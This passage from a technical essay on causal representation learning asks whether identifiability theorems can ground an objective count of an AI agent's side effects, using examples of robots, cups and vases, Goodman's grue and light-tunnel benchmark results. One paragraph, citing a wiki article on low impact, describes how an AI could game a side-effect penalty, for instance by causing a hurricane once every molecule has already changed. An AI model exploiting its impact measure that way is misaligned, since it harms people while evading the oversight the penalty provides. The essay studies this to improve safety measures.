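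$$f(\tilde x_k) = f(x) + \delta'_k$$

for every scene. An encoder that always outputs zero would satisfy this if all the guesses were zero, so the guesses must span the latent space, meaning that combinations of them reach every direction in it.

Under this rule, a given shift in the true variables always produces the same shift in the learned ones, wherever the balls start. If the true shifts also span the space, and the functions are smooth enough, the learned variables must be an affine function of the true ones:

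$$\hat z = Az + c,$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a constant. For two balls, with four coordinates, four shifts in independent directions are enough. But $A$ can still mix all four coordinates, so we can't yet count anything.

Sparsity restricts $A$. The two equations imply $A\delta_k = \delta'_k$. If each true shift moves one latent variable, and each guessed shift $\delta'_k$ is restricted to one non-zero entry, then every column of $A$ has one non-zero entry. Each learned variable is then one of the true variables, in an unknown order and with an unknown scale and origin. This requires knowing that each action moves only one variable, but not which one or how far. If the learner allows two changes per action, it may recover only pairs of variables.

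Ahuja and colleagues prove that a learner can separate blocks of variables, but not the variables inside them, if every action moves one block, the blocks don't overlap, and the learner knows which actions share a block. For example, a hand usually moves a ball sideways and upwards at once. With two balls, the learner could distinguish one ball's position from the other's, but couldn't separate a ball's horizontal position from its vertical position.

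Variables can be separated more finely when blocks overlap. Suppose some actions move ball 1 both horizontally and vertically, while others move both balls horizontally together. The actions on ball 1 require a learned variable $\hat z$ to have the form $a_1 z_{1x} + a_2 z_{1y} + a_3$, and the horizontal actions require the same variable to have the form $b_1 z_{1x} + b_2 z_{2x} + b_3$. The two expressions can be equal for all positions only if $a_2$ and $b_2$ are zero, so $\hat z$ depends only on the horizontal position of ball 1, even though no action moved that coordinate by itself.

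These results assume that an action shifts the variables by the same amount from any starting point. That assumption fits a video game better than a room, where an arm swinging through a given arc moves a vase only if the vase is in the way.

### Unknown interventions on one variable

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* also uses pairs of images, but the second image is taken after the effects of the action have spread. Its theorem requires perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its parents and give it a new random value, such as setting a switch by tossing a coin. Each intervention may target at most one variable, and every variable must be a target somewhere in the data. The learner isn't given the targets. Any two models that fit the pairs then have the same causal graph and the same variables, up to order and any smooth, invertible rescaling of each variable.

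After a perfect intervention, the target's new value is independent of everything in the earlier scene. In any rival model that fits the data equally well, the corresponding variable's new value must also be independent of the earlier scene. For variables on a number line, this requires the rival's variable to be a function of the original variable alone. The argument fails for angles, such as the direction a robot faces. The paper gives two models of angles that fit the same data, although only one of them has an arrow in its graph.

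An idea from the proof may also let us separate the agent's direct changes from their consequences. For each image, the model can compute the noise values that would have produced the scene under the usual mechanisms. When someone pushes the first of 100 dominoes, all of them fall, but only the first one's noise value changes. The mechanism count is the number of noise values that differ between the two images, so the second image doesn't have to be taken just after the push.

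Such pairs are hard to collect because the noise in every other mechanism must stay the same. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) notes that these pairs carry much more information than separate collections of images from before and after an intervention. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) uses separate collections but assumes more about the latent variables, which must depend linearly on one another and have normally distributed noise. The mixing function can be any smooth function that loses no information. With at least one perfect intervention on each of the $d$ latent variables, the data determine the variables and the graph up to order and scale.

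At least $d$ interventions are necessary, even with a linear mixing function. Identifying the 1,000 mechanisms in a room would therefore require at least 1,000 collections of images, each from a different intervention. The guarantee is also much weaker if each intervention only changes the parents' influence instead of removing it. The data then determine which variables are ancestors of which, but not the variables themselves.

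### Interventions that leave the parents' influence in place

A robot may be unable to perform perfect interventions on single variables. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) point out in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that if the variables aren't yet known, it's unclear how anyone could intervene on just one of them. Even when a variable is known, it may be impossible to remove the influence of its causes.

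Suppose a vase sits on a table, and we can measure its position from the corner of the room or from the edge of the table. If people who move the vase always put it back somewhere on the table, the images fit both descriptions, and we can convert one to the other by adding the table's position to the vase's position on the table. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* gives a counterexample of this form for imperfect interventions. Now suppose a robot drags the table across the room with the vase on it. Two variables change if we measure the vase's position from the corner, but only the table's position changes if we measure the vase's from the table. Only one mechanism changes either way, because the vase still follows its usual rule of staying where it is on the table.

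Jin and Syrgkanis show that in a linear model with non-Gaussian noise, $d$ environments can be enough to recover the whole graph, even if each environment changes many mechanisms. But a variable can remain mixed with one of its parents if that parent also directly affects all of the variable's children. The vase meets this condition automatically because it has no children in this example. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that soft interventions cannot remove this ambiguity, even if each one targets a single variable.

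Mixing variables in this way doesn't change the number of mechanisms that differ between two environments. Suppose the learned variable for the vase is the vase's position plus half the table's. The vase's mechanism already takes the table's position as an input, and so does any mechanism that takes the vase's position. Each of them can subtract half the table's position, so the same mechanisms differ whichever variable we use.

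A robot has a record of its own commands, which gives it an advantage over an observer who has only photographs. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded actions along with images over time. In its example, a remote-controlled robot shares a scene with a ball and a tree. A command directly affects the robot's position but not the ball's or the tree's. The paper assumes that latent variables affect one another only from one time step to the next, which is reasonable if the camera is fast enough.

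Their proof has two steps. If a model fits the data, and the effects of the actions vary enough, then its graph of links from actions to variables contains every link in the true graph, up to the order of the variables. If the model also has no more of these links than the true graph, the two graphs must match. The learned version of variable $i$ is then free of variable $j$ unless

$$\text{actions}(i) \subseteq \text{actions}(j),$$

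where $\text{actions}(i)$ is the set of actions that directly affect $i$. For example, suppose one action moves a cup and a saucer, another moves the saucer and a spoon, and a third moves the spoon and the cup. No action moves one object alone, but for any two objects, some action moves one and not the other. The learner can therefore separate all three.

Chen and colleagues take a different approach, which is to identify the mechanisms that changed without recovering the variables or the graph. This is almost exactly what the definition asks for. Their model is linear, with

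$$X = GZ, \qquad \epsilon = BZ,$$

where $G$ is the mixing matrix, $\epsilon$ is the independent noise, and each row of $B$ describes one mechanism. A standard method called independent component analysis recovers the noise terms from the observations, although their order and signs are unknown. If each noise term has its own distinctive distribution, and these distributions are the same in every environment, the learner can match the terms across environments. It then compares the rows that produce them. A row that is the same in both environments, apart from its sign, belongs to a mechanism that hasn't changed.

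Two environments are enough for identification, even if an intervention alters several mechanisms at once or reverses an arrow in the causal graph. With the baseline and the agent's policy as the two environments, the comparison would give $C(\pi)$. It can't give the minimum, $k^*(G)$, because that also depends on policies nobody has tried. The assumption of linear mixing also excludes ordinary camera images, because moving a ball twice as far doesn't change each pixel by twice as much.

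### Sparse links in theorems from 2026

In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of the links that Lachapelle and colleagues study. They try to identify which variables cause a robot's actions, so that a model trained on demonstrations ignores the rest. When a robot stacks two cubes, for example, the right movement depends on the positions of the cubes but not on the tablecloth. They prove that a model that fits the demonstrations must base each part of the action on at least as many variables as the demonstrator did. If the model also has no more links in total than the true mechanism, its pattern of links is correct up to the order of the variables. The model then separates the variables that cause actions from the others as a group, although it may still mix them with one another.

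This theorem requires no interventions and allows the tablecloth's position to be correlated with the cubes', but it isolates the wrong part of the scene for measuring side effects. If the robot drags the tablecloth off the table while stacking the cubes, that is a side effect because the robot moved without taking the tablecloth into account.

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the sparsity argument to the hidden parameters of physical systems, such as masses. In its simplest example, $\theta_0$ affects only $x_0$ and $\theta_1$ affects only $x_1$. If a model instead uses half the sum and half the difference of $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ as its parameters, $x_0$ and $x_1$ each depend on both of them, so the graph has four arrows rather than two. A limit on the number of arrows rules this model out.

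They also let the graph depend on the state of the system. The mass of one ball affects another ball only when they collide, so a graph that covers every possible collision is dense even though few of its arrows matter at any moment. Under their conditions, if the learner can separate a parameter in any of these momentary graphs, that parameter is separate everywhere. This result is encouraging for robots, which affect most objects only by touching them.

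| Work | Data | Main assumptions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | scenes before and just after an action | fixed shifts; the learner knows how many variables move | variables up to order and scale, or only blocks |
| *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* | scenes before and after an intervention | perfect interventions on every variable, one at a time | graph, and variables up to order and any smooth rescaling |
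| Buchholz and colleagues | separate collections of images | the same interventions; linear Gaussian latent variables | graph, and variables up to order and scale |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | at least $d$ environments | linear model and mixing; non-Gaussian noise | graph, and variables up to mixing with some parents |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | images over time with recorded actions | no effects within a time step; as few action links as the truth | action links, and variables up to some mixing |
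| Chen and colleagues | two or more environments | linear model and mixing; matching non-Gaussian noise | which mechanisms changed |
| Cheng and colleagues | images with demonstrated actions | as few links to actions as the truth | the group of variables that cause actions |

### How the ambiguities affect the count

Reordering or rescaling the variables doesn't affect how many mechanisms count as changed. If a variable's distribution given its parents differs under the agent's policy, it still differs after we rename the variable or change its units.

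The size of a change is harder to identify because it depends on the units each learned model uses. If one model measures the vase's position in metres and the cup's in millimetres, and another does the reverse, they can rank the two movements differently. Buchholz and colleagues' theorem is a partial exception, because it recovers the exact size of a shift in units of the variable's own noise. If a vase's position typically varies by one centimetre and a curtain's by twenty, moving each by twenty centimetres is a shift of 20 for the vase and 1 for the curtain, whoever fits the model. This depends on the assumption of normally distributed noise, without which the learner could stretch a variable unevenly and change the relative sizes of its shifts.

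The count also depends on scale, because it needs a minimum size for a change. Setting that minimum in the model's own units would be arbitrary. Using units of noise would make it the same for everyone, but the measure would then be most sensitive to objects that hardly ever move. That seems right for a vase but less so for dust on top of a wardrobe.

Variables that always move together can be identified only as a block. If the robot has only ever carried the cup and saucer as a pair, it may learn a block of two variables, each a mixture of the two positions. Knocking the cup off the saucer would probably change both variables, and so would carrying the pair to another table. Counting changed variables would then give two for each event, and counting changed blocks would give one, so neither count distinguishes an accident from an ordinary delivery.

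Objects that no training action touched cause a similar problem, and they matter more because a careful robot's recordings contain few accidents. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* mentions safety as one reason some interventions may be missing from the data. Suppose a vase and a bookcase stand in different places in different recordings, but the robot never touches either. The condition from Lachapelle and colleagues doesn't guarantee separate variables for the two objects, because the set of actions that affect each one is empty and so is contained in every other set. The learned variables could instead be the sum and difference of their positions.

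The definition might still detect the accident. If the learner has at least separated the robot from the two pieces of furniture, hitting the vase changes some variable that the detour doesn't. The excess would be positive, but we couldn't tell which object the robot had moved, or whether it had moved both.

The problem would be worse if the vase had stood in the same place in every recording. The theorems assume that each latent variable varies, often over every possible value, and a model can fit the recordings without a variable for something that never changes. If the robot then hit the vase, the count might not include the collision. None of these methods can recover a variable that doesn't affect the observations, such as the level of a gas that the camera can't detect.

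Most of the theorems also take the number of variables as given. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows what can happen when this number is too low, though in a different problem, where a network learns from labelled examples. The part of the best representation that the labels depend on is a linear function of the true variables if the representation has enough dimensions, but with too few, the best representation is generally a nonlinear distortion of them. If something similar holds for a robot's model of a room, a model with too few variables could contain some that correspond to nothing in the room.

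### Whether the argument is circular

Several of these theorems assume that actions have sparse effects. The definition then counts those effects, so a critic could object that the count only repeats the assumption.

This objection is correct when there are too few kinds of action. Suppose the variables are the positions of a cup and a saucer, and the robot has two actions:

- Carrying both on a tray shifts the positions by $(1, 1)$.
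- Sliding the cup alone shifts them by $(1, 0)$.

A learner that assumes one change per action can use the saucer's position and the cup's distance from the saucer as its variables. Carrying the tray then changes only the saucer's position, and sliding the cup changes only the distance. The model fits perfectly, and the data contain no evidence that the tray moved two objects. The same construction works for any $d$ independent shifts of $d$ variables, because the learner can use the directions of the shifts as its axes.

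A third action makes the assumption of one change per action testable. Sliding the saucer alone shifts the positions by $(0, 1)$, which changes both the saucer's position and its distance from the cup. No choice of two axes turns all three actions into single changes, so the data refute the assumption, and a learner that requires it will have an error it can't remove.

Lachapelle and colleagues' approach is less vulnerable because it doesn't fix the number of changes in advance. Any model that fits the data must contain all the true links, so the data determine the minimum number of links. If actions really affect most variables, even the sparsest model that fits will be dense. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that when the true graph is fully connected, every representation is equally dense and a preference for sparsity has no effect. A sparse result would therefore be evidence about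 the world, given the theorem's other assumptions. The definition also compares policies, and the sparsity assumption doesn't determine how many more mechanisms a clumsy robot will change than a careful one.

The reply is weaker in practice. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can't directly enforce the condition that its graph has no more arrows than the true one, so they penalize each link instead. Someone has to choose how strong that penalty is, and if it is too strong, the model will leave out real but weak links and the count will be low for the reason the critic gave.

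It also matters which links the learner tries to minimise. An example from Lachapelle and colleagues, with numbers filled in, has two variables that influence each other over time and an action $a$ that affects only one of them:

$$z_1' = 0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 + a + \text{noise}, \qquad z_2' = 0.4z_1 + 0.5z_2 + \text{noise}.$$

If the noise terms are normal with equal variance, the rescaled sum and difference from the start of this section fit the data equally well:

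$$u_1' = 0.9u_1 + \tfrac{a}{\sqrt{2}} + \text{noise}, \qquad u_2' = 0.1u_2 + \tfrac{a}{\sqrt{2}} + \text{noise}.$$

| Description | Links over time | Links from the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1, z_2$ | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| $u_1, u_2$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A learner that minimises only the links from the action will choose the original variables, in which the action directly changes one mechanism, while a learner that minimises the total number of links will choose the sum and difference, in which the action directly changes two. People can choose between these rules without an opinion about what matters in the room, but two people who chose differently would get different counts of changed mechanisms from the same recordings.

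## How the choice of variables enters the definition

The third premise is that recovering the mechanisms requires no value judgement. Identifiability theorems can't establish this, because they take the recordings, the number of variables and the preference for sparsity as given. If two learners differ in these, they can describe the same room differently without either being wrong.

### Two robots and one cup

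A cup stands on a table. Its position is $(x, y)$, where $x$ increases to the east and $y$ to the north. Robot A's arm is on rails that run east-west and north-south, so its two pushes shift the cup by $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Robot B's rails run diagonally, so its two pushes shift the cup by $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$.

Each robot learns the variables in which its own pushes make the fewest changes. By the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues on actions that each move one latent variable, robot A learns $x$ and $y$, up to order and scale. Robot B learns

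$$u = x + y, \qquad v = x - y,$$

because $(1, 1)$ changes $u$ and leaves $v$ alone, while $(1, -1)$ changes $v$ and leaves $u$ alone. Both models fit perfectly, and we can calculate either pair of variables from the other. But the push $(1, 0)$ changes one variable in robot A's model and two in robot B's.

Pooling the recordings doesn't help.

| Push | Changes in $x$ and $y$ | Changes in $u$ and $v$ |
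|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 2 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 2 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 1 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

Four other pairs, such as $y$ and $x - y$, also need six changes. No pair of linear variables needs fewer, because each variable can stay fixed under at most one of the four pushes. We could break the tie by counting how often each push occurs. Suppose robot A made 60 of 100 recorded pushes and robot B made the other 40, with each robot's pushes split equally between its two directions. Then $x$ and $y$ would need 140 changes, and $u$ and $v$ would need 160. If robot B had made the 60, the totals would be reversed, so the choice of variables would depend on which robot had pushed more often.

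The choice of variables can reverse which action counts as having a side effect. Suppose the task is to move the cup at least one unit east, and a robot can make any of the four pushes. In terms of $x$ and $y$, pushing due east changes one mechanism, the fewest possible, so its excess is zero, while pushing north-east has an excess of one. In terms of $u$ and $v$, the two excesses are swapped.

This disagreement comes from the angle of the rails and would arise even if nobody had an opinion about cups. It still breaks the rule that equally accurate descriptions of a room should lead to the same verdict, which Turner also wanted impact measures to follow.

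Sparsity settles the choice of variables in some cases, such as the turned head in Ahuja and colleagues' example. In a room with 30 objects, a model that measures positions from the viewer's eye needs 30 changes for each turn, while a model that uses the viewer's angle and the objects' positions in the room needs one. Sparsity therefore favours the second model when the recordings include many head turns. This is the right result for measuring side effects, because under the first model a robot that looked around before setting off would have a higher side-effect count than one that drove straight into the vase.

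### Grue and other mixed variables

Philosophers have a much older puzzle about choosing between equivalent descriptions, which Nelson Goodman made famous with the word "grue". *Counterfactuals and Grue* defines grue as either green and observed or blue and unobserved. Every emerald that anyone has observed is both green and grue, yet we conclude that all emeralds are green, not that all are grue. Green can also be defined in terms of observation, so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions observation. If "bleen" means blue and observed or green and unobserved, someone who starts with grue and bleen can define green as grue and observed or bleen and unobserved.

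The choice of words would affect a count of changes. When a robot first looks at a green emerald, the emerald goes from bleen to grue but stays green, so looking at it changes the emerald's color in the grue/bleen vocabulary but not in the green/blue one.

A popular reply to Goodman is that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it wouldn't have been grue. Causal models also describe what would happen under different conditions, so one might hope that interventions could pick out the right variables.

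Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows why they may not. Two particles have positions $P_1$ and $P_2$, and each stays where it is unless something moves it. We can describe the same system with

$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2.$$

If $P_1 = 2$ and $P_2 = 3$, then $C = 7$ and $D = 8$. Moving only the first particle to 0 changes $C$ to 3 and $D$ to 6. Changing $C$ from 7 to 4 without changing $D$ requires moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4. An action that is local in one description is non-local in the other, and the two descriptions are mathematically symmetrical.

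Physics, however, gives an objective reason to prefer the positions. The particles occupy separate regions of space, so changing $C$ alone would require adjusting both at the same instant in exactly the right proportion. Spirtes says that no mechanism could do that reliably, barring some bizarre quantum coupling, because it would need a signal faster than light. The same reasoning would favour separate variables for a cup and a vase over their sum and difference. But it doesn't help with the two robots, since $x$ and $y$ describe the same cup in the same place. It also doesn't help with inflation and GDP, or with a file's contents and its permissions.

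Another way to choose variables is to require that they be statistically independent. If people are equally likely to put the cup anywhere on a square table, $x$ and $y$ are independent but $u$ and $v$ are not, because a cup in the far north-east corner must have $v$ near zero. This test favours robot A's variables whichever robot made the recordings. But it works only for some distributions. Spirtes notes that for linear systems with normally distributed variables, infinitely many sets of variables pass such a test. The test would also give a different result if the table were rotated.

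*Green and Grue Causal Variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. It also examines how far we can narrow the choice of variables by considering which interventions are possible or by preferring simpler systems. Both are candidates for an objective criterion, but the robot example shows how each can fail. The robots can make different interventions, and their two descriptions are equally simple.

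*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to illustrate a further difficulty in testing a set of variables with interventions. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, so she predicts that if Omar sets $B$ to 5, $A$ will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal 5 but also fixes $A$ at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well. When he finds an action that leaves $A$'s distribution unchanged, she takes this as proof that she was right. But she accepts an action as an intervention on $B$ only if it has no effect on $A$, so her prediction could not have failed even if $B$ caused $A$.

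Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any way of matching actions to interventions that meets four natural requirements is circular in this sense, so every model that fits the ordinary data passes every experiment. The definition of $C(\pi)$ has the same problem, because it identifies what an agent intervened on by checking which conditional distributions differ. Whatever a push does, robot A's model and robot B's model can both represent it as some set of changed mechanisms, so no push refutes either model. To avoid the circularity, someone has to restrict in advance which real actions count as which interventions, for example by stipulating that a certain motor command moves the cup and nothing else. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse five ways of doing this, and observe that scientists often do it implicitly through experimental protocols and conventions.

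### Criteria that depend on an effect

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014), Franklin-Hall makes a related complaint about James Woodward's manipulation-based theory of causation, arguing that it lacks effective constraints on which variables to use. *Variable Values* discusses two constraints, proportionality and causal economy, that people have proposed as objective guides in medicine.

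Proportionality means choosing a cause that is neither more nor less specific than the effect requires. If a vase breaks whenever something hits it at more than one metre per second, the right variable is whether the impact exceeded that speed, not the exact speed. Someone who wanted to know the size of the fragments would need the exact speed. The criterion is objective once we have chosen the effect, but a definition of side effects has to specify which effects to include. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* explicitly requires a well-defined "effect of interest" before an intervention can be well defined.

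*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to single out an effect. The method starts with detailed measurements of two systems, such as an image and the activity of many neurons. If two detailed states of the first system have the same probabilistic effects on the second, the method treats them as one value of a larger-scale variable. The resulting variables are the coarsest that keep all the information about how manipulating one system affects the other. Coarser variables can be used, but only by ignoring causal information "that is not of interest".

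For a room, this method would combine few states. It would separate a red vase from a blue one because they reflect different light and so have different effects. It would also separate two vases with slightly different scratches. The variables become manageable only if the measurements are crude or someone decides which differences to ignore.

One response is to stop looking for the correct set of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) points out that Woodward first defined causation relative to a set of variables and later dropped this restriction for the most general notion of a cause. If we defined side effects relative to a set too, much as speed is relative to a frame of reference, the two robots' builders could agree that pushing due east has an excess of one relative to $u$ and $v$ and zero relative to $x$ and $y$. But anyone who wants to penalise an agent for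 side effects still has to pick a set. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022) notes that earlier work had produced "no complete theory yet" of which choices are permissible, and proposes its own condition.

### Where people make the choices

In a working system, people settle the question through a series of practical decisions.

| Decision | How it can affect the count |
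|---|---|
| Sensors | A gas leak changes nothing in a model learned from a camera. |
| Grain | A tea set can be one object or a dozen. |
| Training actions | Rails at a different angle lead to different variables. |
| Number of latent variables | With too few, two objects may have to share one. |
| Preference for sparsity | A stronger penalty removes weak links. |
| Labels for actions | The learner may need to know which pushes move the same ball. |
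| Minimum size of a change | A low minimum includes scuffs on the floor. |

Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to measure already builds in a good deal of prior knowledge, and that the right level of detail depends on "the tasks of interest" and on the available data and interventions. For a robot that must find objects it can pick up, they suggest separating an object's intrinsic properties from its pose and appearance. A robot that sorts laundry by colour would need a different division.

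The actions used in training affect the variables that are learned. In the experiments of Ahuja and colleagues with images of two balls, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.99 with the balls' coordinates when each push moved one coordinate. The correlation fell to 0.71 when each push moved a fixed pair of coordinates, and rose to 0.86 when the pushes covered every possible pair. They also show one trained encoder's output for two images that differ only in the position of a single ball. The encoder put that ball further to the right and every other ball slightly further to the left, so a count of changed variables would include all the balls.

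People's values can influence which actions a robot takes during training. People are likely to keep a clumsy robot away from the objects they care about most, so the recordings may show it pushing many cushions but no heirlooms. The heirlooms are then the objects least likely to have separate variables.

### Whether prediction can make the choices

A designer can make some of these decisions without considering what anyone values. For example, the designer can train models with different numbers of latent variables and keep the one that best predicts new recordings. Two people who wanted different things from the robot would end up with the same model. But adding a gas detector because gas can kill people depends on valuing human life. The third premise would hold if predictive accuracy could settle all of these decisions, but someone first has to decide what the model should predict.

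One option is to have the model predict the camera's images, which favors variables that alter the most pixels. If a television fills 2,000 pixels, a crack in the vase fills five, and the model has room for one more variable, tracking the television will usually reduce its error more than tracking the crack.

The designer could instead ask the model to predict only what affects the task. A robot crossing a room needs to know where the vase is, since the vase might be in the way, but not whether the vase is intact. Side effects are changes the task doesn't require, so variables selected for the task are especially likely to leave them out.

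Accuracy may not favour sparse models either. In simulations by Garg and colleagues, the version that allowed every mechanism to shift made the best predictions, even though the simulated world was sparse. A designer who chose the sparsity penalty for predictive accuracy alone might therefore set it to zero and lose the assumption that helped to identify the variables.

The remaining option is to predict everything that anyone could measure. This avoids favouring large or useful objects, but it makes the model far too detailed. A living room of 50 cubic metres contains about $10^{27}$ molecules of air. If the model had a variable for each particle and no minimum effect size, even the gravitational pull of a twitching thumb would count as an effect. The detour and the straight path would then both change every variable, so both would have an excess of zero.

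The wiki article *low impact* describes how an AI might take advantage of this. Any action eventually alters the weather, so an AI that has already changed the position of every air molecule gets no further penalty for arranging the molecules into a hurricane. If only foreseeable effects counted, the AI would be penalized for deliberately causing the hurricane, but it might also be permitted to release a poison as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt.

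The article considers a measure of distance between outcomes that would work in models of the world based on atoms, quarks or quantum fields, and in the cruder models an AI has early in training. Such a measure would remove the need to choose a level of detail, but nobody has written one down.

The article concludes that which variables matter is a "value-laden" question with a complicated answer that is easy to get wrong. It still expresses hope that having few side effects has a simple core that an AI could learn without a list of important things.

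The example of the two robots supports only part of this argument. It shows that the data do not determine the choice of variables, so something else must, but for the robots that was the angle of their rails. A convention, such as a standard camera with a standard learning method, could determine the choice for everyone, and people with very different values could all apply it. But they would have little reason to trust the results unless somebody had checked that the variables covered the things they cared about.

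### Whether different agents would choose the same variables

There may be a better way to choose the variables than by convention. If agents with different bodies and goals tend to find the same variables useful, those variables would reflect the structure of the world more than anyone's preferences. For example, knowing a gas's pressure and temperature helps whether someone wants to build an engine, inflate a tyre or cook under pressure, but hardly anyone could use the position of a particular molecule.

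Schölkopf and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. If the same mechanisms operate across many tasks and environments, an agent with limited data and computing power benefits from having a reusable module for each one. For instance, they suggest that a visual system should factor out changes in lighting, because learning to recognise faces separately under every kind of light would be wasteful. Agents with similar environments and limits might then divide up the world in similar ways.

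Some evidence comes from climate science. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data*, gave a computer program detailed measurements of wind and sea surface temperature across the equatorial Pacific. The program grouped patterns by the relation between wind and temperature, with no information about past climate events. Two of the states it found were El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases that climate scientists had already named. Grouping the temperature patterns alone didn't find El Niño, and neither did grouping wind and temperature together while ignoring the relation between them.

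This result is encouraging because the program recovered a human category from relations between systems, much as a causal method would. But the researchers had chosen the ocean, the latitude and the two quantities in which El Niño is most visible. The measurements were also observational, so the program could not test its categories by intervening.

Even if agents strongly converged on the same variables, those variables would miss some side effects. Two gold rings of the same size and weight behave identically, so few agents would need a variable to record which one belonged to somebody's grandmother, though the owner would certainly notice if a robot swapped them.

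Researchers could test for convergence by putting robots with different arms, sensors and chores in the same homes, then using each robot's model to compare the same new set of careful and clumsy actions. Matching results would be weak evidence if the robots had all learned from one company's recordings. If robots with very different training produced matching results for the broken vase but not for the diagonal push, a definition could keep the matching results and leave the other cases undecided.

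## Experiments on recovering and transferring mechanisms

The fourth premise is that learned mechanisms stay correct in new settings. Experiments usually test two parts of this premise separately. Recovery means that the learned variables match the true ones, and transfer means that the model still works when something about the setting changes. A household robot that has learned the wrong variables will miscount even in the kitchen where it trained. If its variables are correct but stop working in the next kitchen, someone will have to retrain it for every home.

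### Measuring recovery

The usual score for recovery is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. It pairs each true variable with a different learned variable, takes the size of the correlation within each pair, and averages these over all the pairs. Of all the possible pairings, it uses the one with the highest average:

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left|\text{corr}(z_j, \hat z_{\sigma(j)})\right|.$$

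Here $d$ is the number of true variables and $\sigma$ is a pairing. A score of 1 means that every learned variable is a copy of a true one, apart from its units, sign and place in the list.

A score somewhat below 1 can hide a serious problem. Suppose the positions of a cup and a vase, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are independent and vary equally, and a model learns

$$\hat z_1 = z_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} z_1 + z_2.$$

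Each learned variable has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$ with the true variable it matches, so the MCC is 0.89. But moving only the cup changes both learned variables. If people usually move the cup and vase together, so that their positions have a correlation of 0.9, the same model's MCC is 0.99, even though its learned variables are just as mixed as before.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tested the MCC on artificial encoders with controlled mixing. Encoders that mixed correlated variables scored up to 0.97. Even random outputs can score well above zero, because the MCC uses the best pairing. With $m$ random variables and $n$ images, the expected score is roughly $\sqrt{2 \log m / n}$, or about 0.37 for 1,000 variables and 100 images.

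Another common score, $R^2$, measures how much of the variation in the true variables can be predicted from all the learned ones together. In the cup and vase example, $R^2$ is 1 because we can calculate both positions from the two learned variables. A high $R^2$ with a low MCC therefore means the model has kept the information but hasn't separated it.

### The light tunnel

Researchers mostly test causal representation learning methods on synthetic data that fit the methods' own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead tests them on a real machine, a light tunnel with a lamp, a camera, several light sensors and two rotating polarising filters. Its five inputs are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A method succeeds if it recovers these inputs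 from the camera images and sensor readings.

The filters dim the light by a factor that depends on the angle between them, roughly $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ plus a small constant. Reflections from their frames make a halo that reveals each filter's own angle. The images contain enough information to recover all five inputs, since a small network trained on images labelled with the true inputs could do so on new images.

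Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families. The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, compares images from ordinary operation with images from interventions on one input at a time. The multiview method compares different measurements of the same scene, such as a camera image and a sensor reading, and is meant to extract the inputs that affect both. The temporal method, called CITRIS, uses a sequence of images and a record of which input someone changed at each step.

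They ran each method on real data and on data from a simulator of the tunnel. For the contrastive method, they collected 10,000 images from ordinary operation and 10,000 from each of five interventions.

| Method and score | Real tunnel | Simulated tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Temporal: average $R^2$ with the right input | 0.09 | 0.12 |
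| Temporal: highest $R^2$ with a wrong input | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The graph errors are structural Hamming distances, which add one for each missing or extra arrow and two for each reversed one. Gamella and colleagues gave the learned graph the same number of arrows as the true one, so each true arrow that was missing or reversed added two. On the real images, an average of 3.8 true arrows were missing or reversed, and five runs from different random starting points gave very different graphs. On the simulated images, the error was a single arrow. Even one wrong arrow can matter, because reversing the only arrow in the lamp and switch example made one change look like two.

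The simulator always produces the same image for the same inputs, whereas the real lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method is highly sensitive to such noise. They suggest this is because it has to detect interventions in the latent variables, which is a delicate statistical problem.

Noise doesn't explain the other failures, because those methods did about as badly on simulated data. The multiview method recovered the three colours when it compared the camera images with light readings. It couldn't recover the filter angles, even though one of the measurements it compared with the images gave the angle almost directly. The image encoder hadn't learned the angles, although a network of the same design could learn them from labelled examples. Gamella and colleagues tried many training settings and consulted some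 of the methods' developers, but they can't rule out that a different network or more data would have helped.

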